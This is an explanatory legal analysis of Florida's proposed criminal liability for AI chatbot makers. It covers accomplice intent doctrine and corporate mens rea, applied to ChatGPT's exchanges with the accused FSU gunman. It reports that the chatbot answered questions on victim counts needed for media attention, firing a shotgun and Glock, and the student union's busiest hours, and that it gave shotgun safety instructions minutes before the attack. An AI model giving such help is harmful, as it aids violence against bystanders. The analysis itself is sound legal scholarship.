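# Proving a company's intent under Florida's proposed criminal liability for AI chatbots

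## Florida's proposal, the shooting behind it and the legal terms needed

On 8 September 2026 James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI chatbots aid or abet crimes. His office was already investigating OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University (FSU), because the accused gunman had consulted ChatGPT beforehand. For most serious offences, a prosecutor must prove the defendant's state of mind, such as intent or knowledge, as well as the act. It is not obvious how to apply that requirement when the defendant is a company and the conversation was between a customer and a chatbot.

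### The proposal

The law would cover any business that owns, controls or distributes an AI system that takes part in a crime. According to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), it could extend to companies with practical control over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings, apparently to include firms that run a chatbot without formally owning it. The penalties could include fines, restitution (payments to victims) and court-ordered monitoring, in which an outsider checks how the company behaves. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* lists a fourth penalty, suspension of the company's activity in Florida.

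Suspension may be the penalty that matters most, because few fines would trouble a company of OpenAI's size, but losing the Florida market might. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a separate civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's value at over $850 billion and its users in the state in the millions. The state requested an injunction in that suit in September, according to Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026).

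Uthmeier's office released no bill text, and WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* reported that the bill had not yet been drafted. The office also did not specify a mental state. The Capitolist reported that it left open what level of knowledge, intent or involvement prosecutors would have to prove. Uthmeier acknowledged that a company cannot be jailed and said his office was looking at how involved executives were in what their chatbots did. He asked, "What intentionality was there? How aware were they" of the crimes? Intent and awareness are separate questions, and a statute could make either one decisive.

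That was the position in September, and it may have changed since. Unless the governor or the legislature's leaders call a special session, lawmakers cannot take up the proposal before the next regular session begins in March 2027. Uthmeier said he had spoken with several interested legislators. He will still be in office to press them, since he first took the post by appointment from Governor Ron DeSantis and then won election in November (Soule, 2026, *Republican James Uthmeier wins Florida attorney general's race*). Passage is not certain. An earlier Florida push, led by DeSantis, to ban companion chatbots for minors failed after the White House worked against it behind the scenes.

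### The shooting and the chat logs

Shortly before noon on 17 April 2025, a gunman opened fire at the student union on FSU's Tallahassee campus, killing two men, Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba. News reports give the number of wounded as either five or six. The Tallahassee Police Department's *Statement from Chief Revell* (2025), issued that day, lists five surviving victims hit by gunfire and one more person hurt while running away, so both figures have a basis. Officers shot and arrested Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old FSU student.

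Ikner had used ChatGPT for over a year. The local state attorney's office gave reporters the logs, more than 13,000 messages going back to March 2024, and Orlando Weekly carried a long account of them by the Florida Phoenix, a news site. Many of the messages are about everyday matters such as homework, haircuts, weight loss and what to wear. But Ikner also made repeated suicidal remarks and asked at least three times about Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. In March 2025, according to WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026), he asked whether the killers at Columbine High School and Virginia Tech counted as terrorists. When he raised his mental health, ChatGPT at times suggested a counsellor or a crisis line. Anyone reading the logs after the attack can pick out the messages that led up to it, but someone reading them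 as they came in would have had to find those messages among thousands about other things.

The exchanges from the morning of the shooting are the core of the state's case. Ikner asked, "If there was a shooting at FSU, how would the country react?" ChatGPT described a campus lockdown, national media and presidential condolences. He also asked when the last school shooting had been. At 9:27 a.m. he asked how many victims it usually takes to get media attention. ChatGPT gave the "unofficial bar" as three or more dead, not counting the shooter, and added that fewer could be enough at a major college. A minute later he asked about "3 plus at fsu", and ChatGPT answered that such a shooting would almost certainly get national coverage.

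Over about two hours, he also asked how to fire a shotgun and a Glock handgun, how Florida treats school shooters and when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT answered in detail. It warned him that a 9mm cartridge would be dangerous in a shotgun, then asked what he planned to use it for so it could recommend the right firearm or ammunition. At 11:54, three minutes before the first shots, he asked which button took the safety off a Remington 12-gauge shotgun, and ChatGPT gave him instructions.

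Neither Orlando Weekly nor WKMG quotes a message in which Ikner told ChatGPT that he was going to shoot anyone. The state's civil complaint puts the matter more strongly than the quoted messages do. In the complaint, Ikner asked how many people he would "need to kill to become notorious"; in the log as Orlando Weekly printed it, he asked how many victims it takes to get on the media. The complaint also has ChatGPT explaining the Glock minutes before the attack, where Orlando Weekly has the shotgun. The second difference is minor, but the first could decide a case about intent, since a question about killing people to become famous states a motive and a question about news coverage leaves the reader to infer one. (The inference is not hard, given what he asked next.)

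### The investigation and OpenAI's answer

Uthmeier announced an investigation into OpenAI on 9 April 2026, and on 21 April he announced a criminal one, run by Florida's Office of Statewide Prosecution. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) sets out the legal theory. If someone commits or attempts a crime, Florida law may treat anyone who aided, abetted or counseled them as a principal, meaning as responsible as the perpetrator. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder."

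Prosecutors also sent OpenAI subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over records. They sought:

- for the period from 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026, all policies and internal training materials on users' threats to harm others, on users' threats to harm themselves, and on cooperation with law enforcement, including the reporting of past, present or future crimes, with the dates of any changes;
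- for 1 March 2024, 1 October 2024 and 17 April 2025, an organisation chart of executives, directors, department heads and senior managers, and a list of all employees working on ChatGPT with their titles or roles;
- on the shooting itself, all media and public statements that OpenAI had released.

These records would show what rules OpenAI had for dangerous users and who was in charge of them, but not whether anyone at the company had noticed Ikner. The announced list does not request internal alerts about his account or the names of employees who reviewed it, though prosecutors may have asked for these separately, and they already had the chat logs. Uthmeier seems to have considered the policies important. According to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*, he said he would decide about the company's criminal liability based on what the subpoenas turned up.

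Later in April his office extended the investigation to the killings of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, Nahida Bristy and Zamil Limon. Prosecutors have said that the man accused of killing them, Hisham Abugharbieh, asked ChatGPT what would happen if someone put a body in a garbage bag and threw it in a dumpster. He asked this days before the students went missing, according to WZID's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. He allegedly also asked about possessing a firearm and whether neighbours could hear a gunshot, and, according to the civil complaint, about changing a car's identification number. The timing matters because criminal law treats helping someone prepare a killing differently from helping him hide one afterwards.

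OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman Kate Waters called the FSU shooting a tragedy and said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources online and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (Schneider, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*, 2026). A longer version of her statement, in Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), describes ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use every day for legitimate purposes. The company also says that it learned of the shooting in late April 2025, found an account it believed to be Ikner's and gave the information to the police on its own initiative. It did not answer the Florida Phoenix's questions about how its reporting system works or when it contacted the police.

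OpenAI's point that the information was public concerns how much ChatGPT's answers helped, and it is a weak defence on its own. A friend who looks up the busiest hour for a man he knows to be planning a massacre has helped him, even if the man could easily have looked it up himself. The company's stronger point concerns its state of mind, since it offered a general tool to an enormous number of people and says it identified this user only after the attack. Uthmeier answers that the questions should have raised a red flag in time, and that OpenAI should have alerted the police so that they could assess the threat.

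The investigation was still open on 8 September, when Uthmeier made his proposal, and no jury has yet decided whether Ikner committed the crime that OpenAI is supposed to have aided. WTOP's *Trial date for suspect in Florida State mass shooting has been postponed* (2025) reports that he has pleaded not guilty to two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. His trial was first set for November 2025, then for October 2026, and is now due to begin on 8 June 2027, according to WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*. In that report, the state attorney, Jack Campbell, says the defence still has work to finish, including on Ikner's mental status. More than 200 AI messages are already in evidence in the case.

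### The act, the mental state and five levels of blame

Most crimes have two parts. The *actus reus* is the act the crime requires, or the failure to act where the law imposes a duty to act. The *mens rea* is the mental state that must accompany it. A prosecutor must usually prove both, because the act alone may have been an accident.

Mental states come in grades, which one example can illustrate. A roofer throws a broken tile off a roof, and it hits a man on the pavement below. The act and the injury are the same at every grade.

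If the roofer aims the tile at the man because he wants to hurt him, he acts with *purpose*, or conscious intent. If he only wants to get rid of the tile, but sees a crowd packed against the wall and is practically certain that the tile will hit someone, he acts with *knowledge*. (Knowledge can also concern a present fact, such as someone standing there.) If he realises that people often use the pavement and that there is a serious chance someone is below, but throws the tile without looking, he acts with *recklessness*, which means seeing a serious and unjustified risk and taking it anyway.

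The roofer is *negligent* if it never occurs to him that anyone might be below, though a reasonably careful roofer would have thought of it and checked. *Strict liability* requires no particular mental state. The roofer fences off the pavement, looks down and shouts a warning, but a man climbs over the fence and the tile hits him. If the law punishes anyone whose tile strikes a passer-by, the roofer is guilty, and his precautions can at most reduce his sentence.

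The line between recklessness and negligence causes the most confusion, and Florida's terminology adds to it. The state's standard for criminal carelessness is called *culpable negligence*, but it requires reckless disregard for human life or safety, which is much more than ordinary negligence.

Uthmeier's public remarks involve several of these levels. He asks what "intentionality" there was, which is a question about purpose. He also asks how aware executives were, which is a question about knowledge if he means awareness of a particular crime, or about recklessness if he means awareness of a general danger. CBS News describes a rule under which any company whose AI product participates in a crime is liable. Read literally, that is strict liability, but a news summary shouldn't be read as statutory language. The choice among these levels would affect who could be convicted more than anything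 else announced in September.

His remark that he would charge ChatGPT with murder if it were a person leaves out a further step in proving intent. A person who read the questions and worked out where they led would have one mind, as the roofer does, and the only difficulty would be finding out what was in it. OpenAI has many employees, so prosecutors would have to show whose state of mind counts as the company's, and that it was a guilty one.

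### The investigation and the proposed law are separate

The criminal investigation of OpenAI rests on Florida law as it stood when the conversations took place. Even if the legislature passes the September proposal, prosecutors could not use it against OpenAI over the FSU shooting. The US Constitution forbids states to pass *ex post facto* laws, which punish conduct that was lawful when it took place or increase the punishment for a crime after the fact. Florida's constitution contains the same ban.

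The ban covers individual provisions of a new law as well as the offence as a whole. If existing law requires intent for a given charge and a 2027 statute requires only recklessness, prosecutors could rely on recklessness for conduct after the statute takes effect, but they would still have to prove intent for conduct in April 2025. A new penalty, such as suspending a company's business in the state, would also apply only to conduct after the statute takes effect. Prosecutors could not apply the new law to the chats that preceded the University of South Florida killings either.

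An attorney general can want a clearer statute for future cases and still believe that he can win under the old one, so the proposal is only weak evidence that Uthmeier thinks existing law does not reach OpenAI. Some of his prosecutors may think that. Whether he could win under existing law depends first on what Florida already requires to convict a person who helps someone else commit a crime.

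## What Florida must prove about the mind of someone who helps a crime

Florida punishes a person who helps with a murder as severely as the person who commits it, but only if the helper consciously intended the murder to happen. Carelessness is not enough, and neither is knowingly standing by while someone else commits a crime. The rule comes from a one-sentence statute and a short instruction that trial judges read to juries. Most of Uthmeier's difficulty comes from the instruction.

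### The statute and the jury instruction

Section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes, *Principal in first degree*, makes a person a principal in the first degree if he commits an offence or "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" it. The state can charge, convict and punish the helper as if he had committed the offence himself, even if he was not there. The text is current through fall 2025 and matches the 1985 version except for the added words "or she".

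Section 777.011 does not mention a mental state, but Florida's courts have required intent since at least 1933. Justice Barkett (1988), writing for the Florida Supreme Court in *Staten v. State*, restated the rule that a helper must intend the crime and do something to assist the person who carries it out.

Jurors hear a fuller version, standard instruction 3.5(a). *Hayes v. State* (2013), a Florida District Court of Appeal decision, quotes the instruction's 1995 wording unchanged. Jurors must find that someone committed or attempted a crime, that the defendant had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done", and that the defendant did or said something that was meant to, and did, "incite, cause, encourage, assist or advise" the perpetrator. If they find all of this, they must treat the defendant as though he had done everything the perpetrator did. Orinthid Hayes, who was appealing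 a 30-year sentence for a home invasion robbery, objected to that "must" because section 777.011 says only that a helper "may" be punished as a principal. The judges rejected his argument, holding that anyone who fits the definition is a principal and that "may" refers to the state's power to punish that person.

In the FSU case, the easiest requirement to meet is that a crime took place. Two men are dead, and others survived gunshot wounds, which would support charges of attempted murder. Ikner has pleaded not guilty, but Florida prosecutors can try a helper without first convicting the perpetrator. They would have to prove at the helper's trial that the murder took place.

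Conscious intent is the hard part. Before 1995, jurors had to find that the helper knew what was going to happen, and that he intended either to take part actively or to share in an expected benefit. According to the Supreme Court of Florida's *Standard Jury Instructions in Criminal Cases (95-2)* (1995), the committee that drafts the state's jury instructions thought both requirements were mistaken. It objected that the first called for "an element of prescience not generally required for criminal intent", and it could not find the second in the statute or in the appeal decisions. The court approved the committee's new wording.

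The change helped prosecutors, who no longer have to show that a helper foresaw how the crime would unfold or stood to gain from it. But they must still meet a demanding standard, and some of Uthmeier's remarks fall well short of it. At his April press conference, reported in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, he said his office would look at "who knew what, designed what or should have known what". "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and negligence cannot make anyone a principal. He also said that people should be held accountable if they knew such tragedies might happen and still made a profit. Knowing that something might happen is at most recklessness, not intent, even if the person profits.

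The last requirement, a helpful act or word, fits a chatbot conversation fairly well, since advice counts as help, though silence does not. Uthmeier argues that OpenAI should have alerted the police. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, a federal lawsuit similarly faults OpenAI for not building ChatGPT with guardrails that would let someone know police might be needed. A civil court can consider that claim, but in a prosecution under the principals law, the state would have to rely on what ChatGPT told Ikner. Barkett made a related point about people who help criminals after the crime, noting that failing to report a crime does not make anyone an accessory.

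### Why presence and knowledge are not enough

Susan Staten and four other people planned to rob a drug dealer. Three of the others carried out the robbery, shot the dealer dead and wounded a bystander, while Staten and the fourth waited in the car. She then drove the group to her mother's house. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, armed robbery and aggravated battery, and she received prison sentences totaling 213 years.

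Staten argued on appeal that the evidence proved only that she knew of the crime by the time she drove away, not that she had intended beforehand to take part. Barkett agreed that the law distinguishes knowing an offence is under way from participating with criminal intent, and that driving the perpetrator to and from the scene does not prove participation. Staten lost on the facts, because there was direct testimony that she had been present many times while the others planned the robbery, and the group had discussed it again on the drive there. Jurors could infer from this, and from her waiting across the street, that she was part of the plan.

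Barkett took the rule from *Collins v. State* (1983), which concerned the burglary of a Winn-Dixie supermarket. An eyewitness had identified Collins as the man who looked over the store beforehand and dropped off the burglar, but the witness withdrew that identification at trial. The only remaining evidence was Collins's presence at the scene and his questionable behaviour when the police stopped him.

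The defendant in *West v. State* (1991) drove a car whose passengers got out and attempted a robbery. He said he had not known that they planned to rob anyone or that they were armed. The state pointed to his presence, his driving and his later attempts to hide the guns. The appeal court held that this evidence did not prove he intended to take part, although trying to hide the guns was suspicious. Prosecutors must meet the same test in minor cases. The Florida District Courts of Appeal (2012) recited it in *Hall v. State*, which concerned a driver whose truck two women got into after taking cosmetics from a CVS pharmacy.

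The drivers in these cases plainly helped the people they drove. The dispute was about what the drivers knew beforehand and whether they had joined in, and planning sessions were the best evidence of that. Nobody has reported anything comparable to a planning session between Ikner and ChatGPT, unless the chats themselves count as one.

A defendant like West would find it somewhat harder to win today. Florida's appeal courts used to overturn a conviction that rested wholly on circumstantial evidence unless that evidence ruled out every reasonable explanation consistent with innocence. The Florida Supreme Court dropped that standard in *Bush v. State* (2020). Appeal judges now ask whether a rational jury could have found the defendant guilty beyond a reasonable doubt. The state must still prove intent, but appeal judges will defer more to jurors who infer it.

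The court did throw out Staten's convictions as an accessory after the fact, meaning someone who helps a felon avoid arrest or punishment. It reasoned that a person who intended the crime from the start cannot also be someone who decided to help only once it was over. That distinction bears on the University of South Florida killings, where prosecutors say the suspect asked about putting a body in a dumpster days before the students went missing. A human adviser who knew what he was planning and answered him then would be at risk of a murder charge as a principal. If he had asked the day after the killings, the charge would be the separate, lesser one of accessory after the fact.

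### The helper's mind in a premeditated murder

In April Uthmeier named the charge he thought a human in ChatGPT's position would face: "principal in first-degree murder". The ordinary form of first-degree murder requires premeditation. Under the definition that the Supreme Court of Florida approved in 1995, a killing is premeditated if it comes after a conscious decision to kill. There is no fixed minimum time between the decision and the killing, but it must be long enough for the killer to reflect.

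The principals instruction makes the helper answerable for what the perpetrator did, even if the helper never touched a gun. But it does not show that he shared the perpetrator's state of mind. For example, a man might lend his cousin a pistol, believing the cousin wants to scare a neighbour, when the cousin has decided to kill the neighbour. The lender may be guilty of some crime, but he has neither intended a killing nor reflected on one.

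Florida prosecutors can meet the intent requirement by showing either that the helper had the required intent himself or that he knew the perpetrator had it. Barkett took these alternatives from *Stark v. State* (1975). For premeditated murder, the state would try to prove either that the helper had himself decided that people should die or that he knew the gunman had decided to kill them.

The second of these matters because knowledge is usually easier to prove than desire. It also seems inconsistent with the rule that knowledge is not enough. The likeliest way to reconcile them is to treat knowledge as evidence of intent. If someone knows what a robber plans and hands him a gun, jurors have good reason to think the helper wanted the robbery to go ahead. On this reading, knowledge counts only when it comes with deliberate help, so a bystander's knowledge would not count, and jurors could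 still decide that a helper did not want the crime. A defence lawyer would also point out that *Stark* is twenty years older than the present instruction, and that the jurors will hear the words "conscious intent".

Florida also has a felony-murder rule, under which a death during certain serious felonies can be murder even though nobody decided to kill. A person who plans a robbery and sits in the car can be convicted of murder if someone dies during it. The rule would not help prosecutors much with the FSU shooting, because they would still have to show that the helper intended the underlying felony, and the only felony reported there is the shooting.

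### Wanting the crime or only knowing of it

American lawyers have argued for most of a century about whether a helper must want the crime to succeed or need only know about it. The best-known statement of the stricter view came from Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, in *United States v. Peoni* (1938). Peoni sold counterfeit banknotes to a man named Regno, who sold them to a man named Dorsey. The police caught Dorsey trying to spend them. All three men knew the notes were counterfeit. Prosecutors charged Peoni with aiding Dorsey's possession of the notes, but Hand's court reversed the conviction. Hand concluded that the traditional words for helping a crime all required the helper to "seek by his action to make it succeed". Peoni had been paid and did not care what Regno did with the notes.

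Another federal appeals judge, John Parker, disagreed two years later in *Backun v. United States*. He gave the example of a man who sells a gun knowing that the buyer means to commit murder with it, and thought it would be strange if the seller could escape conviction by showing that he had charged the full price. But a general rule based on knowledge could make criminals of people who sell ordinary things to disreputable buyers, because sellers often have some idea of what their customers are doing.

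The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, had to choose between these views when it wrote the Model Penal Code, a template for state legislatures published in 1962. An early draft would have convicted anyone who knowingly gave substantial help to a crime, but the institute rejected this and required the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence. The code has a separate provision for crimes defined by a result, such as a death. Someone who purposely helps with the dangerous conduct needs only the mental state towards the result that the crime itself requires. For example, a person who encourages a reckless driver can share the guilt for a reckless killing. The provision would not lower the mental state needed for premeditated murder, because that crime requires a decision to kill.

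The US Supreme Court considered what a helper must know in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014). Justus Rosemond had taken part in a marijuana deal in which the buyer ran off with the drugs and one of the sellers opened fire. Prosecutors could not be sure that Rosemond had fired, so they argued that he had either fired the gun or aided the crime of using a gun in a drug deal. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the court, accepted that a person who actively takes part in a crime with full knowledge of what it involves has the intent required of a helper. But he must have that knowledge early enough to have a realistic chance of walking away. The jury had not heard about that condition, so the court sent the case back.

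In a footnote in *Rosemond*, Kagan described a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal, "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used". The court expressed no view on what, if anything, would prove that he had the intent of an accomplice. The decision therefore covers someone who joins a drug deal, but the law on indifferent suppliers remains roughly as Hand and Parker left it.

Federal decisions about federal crimes do not bind Florida's courts on the meaning of section 777.011, but the two systems have similar rules. Both require intent, and both let prosecutors prove it from what a participant knew. Florida's phrase "conscious intent" is closer to Hand's view than to Parker's. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers on AI and criminal liability, the general American rule is also fairly strict. An accomplice must usually act with the purpose of seeing the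 crime succeed, and knowledge alone is not enough.

### A human adviser in ChatGPT's place

Taking Uthmeier's claim about ChatGPT literally is one way to test it. Suppose that Ikner spent the morning of 17 April 2025 texting a man who knew about guns and the campus, and that the man's replies matched ChatGPT's word for word.

Such a man would quite plausibly be charged. A charge requires only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe he committed the crime, although Florida also requires a grand jury to approve a charge of first-degree murder. A grand jury that read those texts after two deaths might well approve it. But a conviction requires proof of every element beyond a reasonable doubt, and a judge who thinks the evidence for any one element is too weak to convince a rational jury must acquit.

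Some of what the adviser sent was useful, but the state would still have to prove that it assisted the crime. The last answer reported by Orlando Weekly, sent three minutes before the attack, explained the safety on a shotgun. According to WKMG, investigators said Ikner used a shotgun and a Glock, while PBS describes him firing a handgun. If the handgun caused the deaths and injuries, the adviser's lawyer would argue that the shotgun answer had not assisted those crimes. Prosecutors would reply that the adviser had also explained how to fire a Glock and when the student union was busiest. They would not need to prove that the attack would have failed without his help.

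His guilt then depends on what he was thinking. Suppose he suspected nothing and assumed that Ikner was writing a paper on how the media cover shootings and had recently taken up target practice. He is not guilty, because he did not intend for anyone to be shot or for his answers to help with a shooting. This is true even if a more alert person would have suspected a shooting. But jurors may not believe that he suspected nothing.

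Now suppose that he did suspect. The question about "3 plus at fsu" bothered him, and the gun questions bothered him more, but he told himself that people ask about all sorts of things and kept answering. He saw a serious risk and ignored it, which is recklessness. Florida could not convict him as a principal to murder by proving only that. Prosecutors might argue *willful blindness*, the rule that courts can treat a person as knowing a fact if he believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. But that would establish only knowledge, and they would still have to persuade the jury to infer intent. The reported chat also fits the rule badly, because ChatGPT at one point asked Ikner what he planned to use the gun for, and a person who is avoiding an answer does not usually ask for it.

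The case would be very different if Ikner had told the adviser his plan. Suppose Ikner texted at half past nine that he was going to shoot people at the student union before lunch, and the adviser believed him, told him when the building was busiest and later explained how to take the safety off. A jury could convict the adviser of first-degree murder, because he knew that Ikner had decided to kill, had more than two hours to reflect or stop replying, and gave answers that fitted the plan. In theory, he could rely on Hand's distinction and argue that he never wanted anyone to die and only answered what he was asked. But few jurors would accept that from someone who had explained the safety catch to a man he knew was about to shoot people.

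The adviser's guilt would depend on what he sent after he learned of the plan. If Ikner had told him of the plan at 11:50, his earlier answers would not count as intentional help, but a single useful reply at 11:54 could be enough. If he learned of it only from the evening news, after the crime, he would not be guilty as a principal.

### What the reported messages could prove

None of the exchanges that news organisations have quoted includes such an announcement, so prosecutors would have to persuade jurors that the questions together amounted to one.

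They have a fair amount of evidence besides the morning's questions about media coverage, guns and the student union. According to Orlando Weekly, Ikner told ChatGPT the night before the attack that he believed God had given up on him. When he asked about the last school shooting, ChatGPT said it was two days earlier and suggested it had received little coverage because nobody died. Its answer about how many deaths attract national attention also mentioned attacks with at least five wounded and attacks by a student. WKMG reports that Ikner also asked whether all school shooters end up in maximum security prisons.

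A prosecutor would tell the jury that the questions together show a motive, a place, weapons, a time and some curiosity about the punishment. Plenty of people have an innocent reason to ask any one of them, but it is much harder to think of an innocent person who asks all of them in one morning, about his own university. The prosecutor would argue that the adviser must have understood Ikner's plan by 11:54, and that a man who understands it and then explains how to make a shotgun ready to fire intends the shooting that follows. On the prosecution's reading of *Stark*, it would be enough that the adviser knew what Ikner intended.

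The order of the questions matters to this argument, but the reports give different orders. WKMG puts the student union question last, after the questions about guns, whereas Orlando Weekly ends with the question about the shotgun safety at 11:54. If the adviser explained the guns before anything pointed to a time and place, those explanations are weaker evidence of his intent. The timestamps in the full log would show which order is correct.

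Uthmeier's summary of the chats is harsher than the quoted messages. He said that ChatGPT had advised on what time of day "would be appropriate for the shooting" and on where on campus to find more people. In the question WKMG printed, Ikner asked when the FSU student union was busiest. He had chosen the building himself and did not mention a shooting, and a student looking for a quiet table might ask the same thing. An adviser who recommends a crowded target for a shooting has taken part in planning it, so if the log contains an exchange that matches Uthmeier's description, it would be far better evidence than anything the press has quoted.

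OpenAI's point that the information was public is a stronger defence on intent than on whether the answers helped. People who want a crime to succeed tend to do something for the criminal that they would not do for anyone else, such as keeping watch, lying for him or suggesting a better plan. A hunter, a journalist or a new student could have received most of the reported answers by asking the same questions. A defence lawyer would also point out that asking what a gun is for presumably shows that the user does not know.

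Prosecutors can answer that last point by noting that ChatGPT offered to recommend a gun or ammunition before being told the purpose. If a person had made that offer, it would look like either willingness to help whatever the purpose or a shop assistant's ordinary manner. Jurors would want to know how Ikner replied, but Orlando Weekly does not report a reply.

On the reported messages alone, prosecutors would probably convince a jury that a human adviser had suspected something, and might convince it that he knew. The case for conscious intent is much weaker, because nothing quoted so far shows the adviser approving of an attack, urging one or shaping his answers around one. Under the old rule for circumstantial evidence, an appeals court would probably have overturned a murder conviction. Since *Bush*, a conviction would be more likely to survive appeal, but that would still be doubtful.

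Uthmeier's comparison to a human adviser also helps his case more than it should. When jurors ask whether a man must have understood a series of questions, they rely on knowing that people remember what they heard ten minutes ago and become alarmed. That inference may not work for ChatGPT. Orlando Weekly describes it apparently losing track of the age of a girl Ikner was in contact with, months after he had told it she was 15. If the human adviser in the comparison remembered all 13,000 messages perfectly, he would be more suspicious of Ikner than the record supports.

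To turn the reported chats into a case on which a jury could safely convict a human adviser, the full logs would have to contain at least one of the following, dated before the last useful answer:

- a statement by Ikner that he was going to attack people, or a hint so plain that nobody could take it for anything else;
- a reply to the question about what the gun was for that disclosed the plan;
- answers fitted to an attack, such as advice on reaching more victims or on getting past the police;
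- words of approval or encouragement after the plan had become clear.

A disclosure in either of the first two forms would prove knowledge, and the answers that followed would be the evidence of intent. A disclosure in either of the other two forms would itself be evidence of intent. The Florida Phoenix's reporters might have missed or omitted a stated plan, but it would have been the most newsworthy line in the file. Even if such a message exists, Ikner sent it to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's employees may never have read it.

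## How a company can be said to intend or know something

A company has no mind of its own, so a court that convicts one of a crime requiring intent must attribute somebody's intent to it. American courts usually look for an employee who had that intent. If nobody at OpenAI intended the FSU shooting or knew that it was coming, prosecutors would have to persuade a court to combine what several employees knew, or to treat ChatGPT as part of the company's mind.

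### An employee's state of mind

The usual method goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). Federal law required railways to publish their freight rates and forbade discounts for favoured customers. The New York Central published a rate of 23 cents per 100 pounds for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit. Its traffic managers agreed to refund five cents of that to keep a Detroit dealer from sending his sugar by water. A jury convicted the railway and its assistant traffic manager, and the railway was fined $108,000.

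The railway argued on appeal that the fine punished innocent shareholders, and that its board had not authorised the refunds and could not lawfully have authorised a crime anyway. Justice William Day, writing for the court, rejected these arguments. He reasoned that a company can act only through its officers and agents. Where a crime consists of purposely doing what a statute forbids, he saw no good reason not to charge companies with the "knowledge and purposes of their agents". He added that the laws against refunds had been unenforceable when only individuals faced punishment, because the railways were the ones that gained.

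Lawyers call the resulting rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". Today, prosecutors must show that an employee or other agent committed the crime with the required mental state, while doing his job, and at least partly to benefit the company. He can break company rules and still be doing his job. Day pointed out that employers in civil cases are liable even for acts they expressly forbade, and he described criminal liability as only a step further. So a written policy against helping violent users would not by itself protect OpenAI if an employee ignored it.

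The rule lets prosecutors rely on the mental states of a wide range of people, but it does not lower the mental state they must prove. To convict OpenAI as a principal to murder, they would still need to show that an employee had the conscious intent Florida requires of anyone who helps commit a crime. Day also accepted that the nature of some crimes prevents companies from committing them, though he did not list any.

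### The narrower rule for senior managers

Respondeat superior can make a company with thousands of careful employees guilty because of one employee's crime. The Model Penal Code has a narrower rule for most serious crimes, under which a company is guilty only if its board of directors or a "high managerial agent" authorised, requested, commanded, committed or recklessly tolerated the offence. A high managerial agent is an officer, or anyone else whose duties are so important that his conduct can fairly be taken to represent company policy. For minor offences, and for regulatory offences that legislators plainly meant to apply to companies, the company is guilty if any employee commits the offence while acting within his job.

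Some states have adopted versions of this. Under Tennessee's statute, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Corporate Liability*, any agent's conduct can make a company guilty of a misdemeanour, but other offences generally require the involvement of the board or a high managerial agent. The statute also replaces "recklessly tolerated" with "knowingly tolerated", so a manager who only took the risk that his staff would commit a crime would not make the company guilty.

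The narrower rule ties a company's guilt to the people who decide what it does, which seems fairer to its other employees and its shareholders. But it also rewards senior managers for avoiding bad news, which is easier in a large company than in a small one.

### Florida's rule

Florida's criminal statutes can apply to companies because Florida Statutes' *Definitions* (2024) defines "person" to include corporations "where the context will permit". OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the context of first-degree murder does not permit this, since the penalty is death or life imprisonment and a company can suffer neither. Prosecutors would reply that a company can help someone commit a crime, and that Florida has charged a company with homicide before, when it prosecuted the aircraft maintenance firm SabreTech.

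Florida's test for attributing an employee's crime to a company appears in the District Court of Appeal's decision in *State v. Municipal Auto Sales, Inc.* (1969). According to the charges, two salesmen at a Miami dealership told two customers that a 1964 Corvair cost $1,150 and had them sign a blank contract. The contract came back with a price of $1,547. The trial judge dismissed the case against the dealership because he found no allegation that the dealership itself had committed a crime. On appeal, Judge Pearson reinstated the case. He wrote that a company can be guilty of its employees' crimes if they commit them in the course of their employment and to further its business, and if the company authorised or acquiesced in them.

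Pearson held that the dealership had acquiesced in the fraud by knowingly receiving its benefits, since it had allegedly kept the customers' down payment and collected the rest from a bank. A stricter reading of the requirement of authorisation or acquiescence would bring Florida close to the Model Penal Code.

Four years later, the Florida District Court of Appeal's *West Valley Estates, Inc. v. State* (1973) went further. A land company had a permit to dredge the Caloosahatchee River, and Wittman, the vice-president in charge of its Florida operation, told the contractor to dredge beyond the permit's limits. The company called him a "mere salaried employee". Neither its board nor its president had authorised the extra dredging or known about it. Chief Judge Mann still upheld the company's conviction. He repeated Pearson's test and adopted a Massachusetts rule that a company is guilty of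 crimes an agent commits in the part of its business where he is "vested with the authority to act" for it. He added that Wittman's title was not essential.

Mann also distinguished a company's crime from an employee's private one by looking at who benefited. The land company had relied on a New York case in which a fur shop's salesman resold coats that customers had already put deposits on. Mann observed that somebody might have pocketed the money in that case, whereas the dirt from the river went onto the land company's property.

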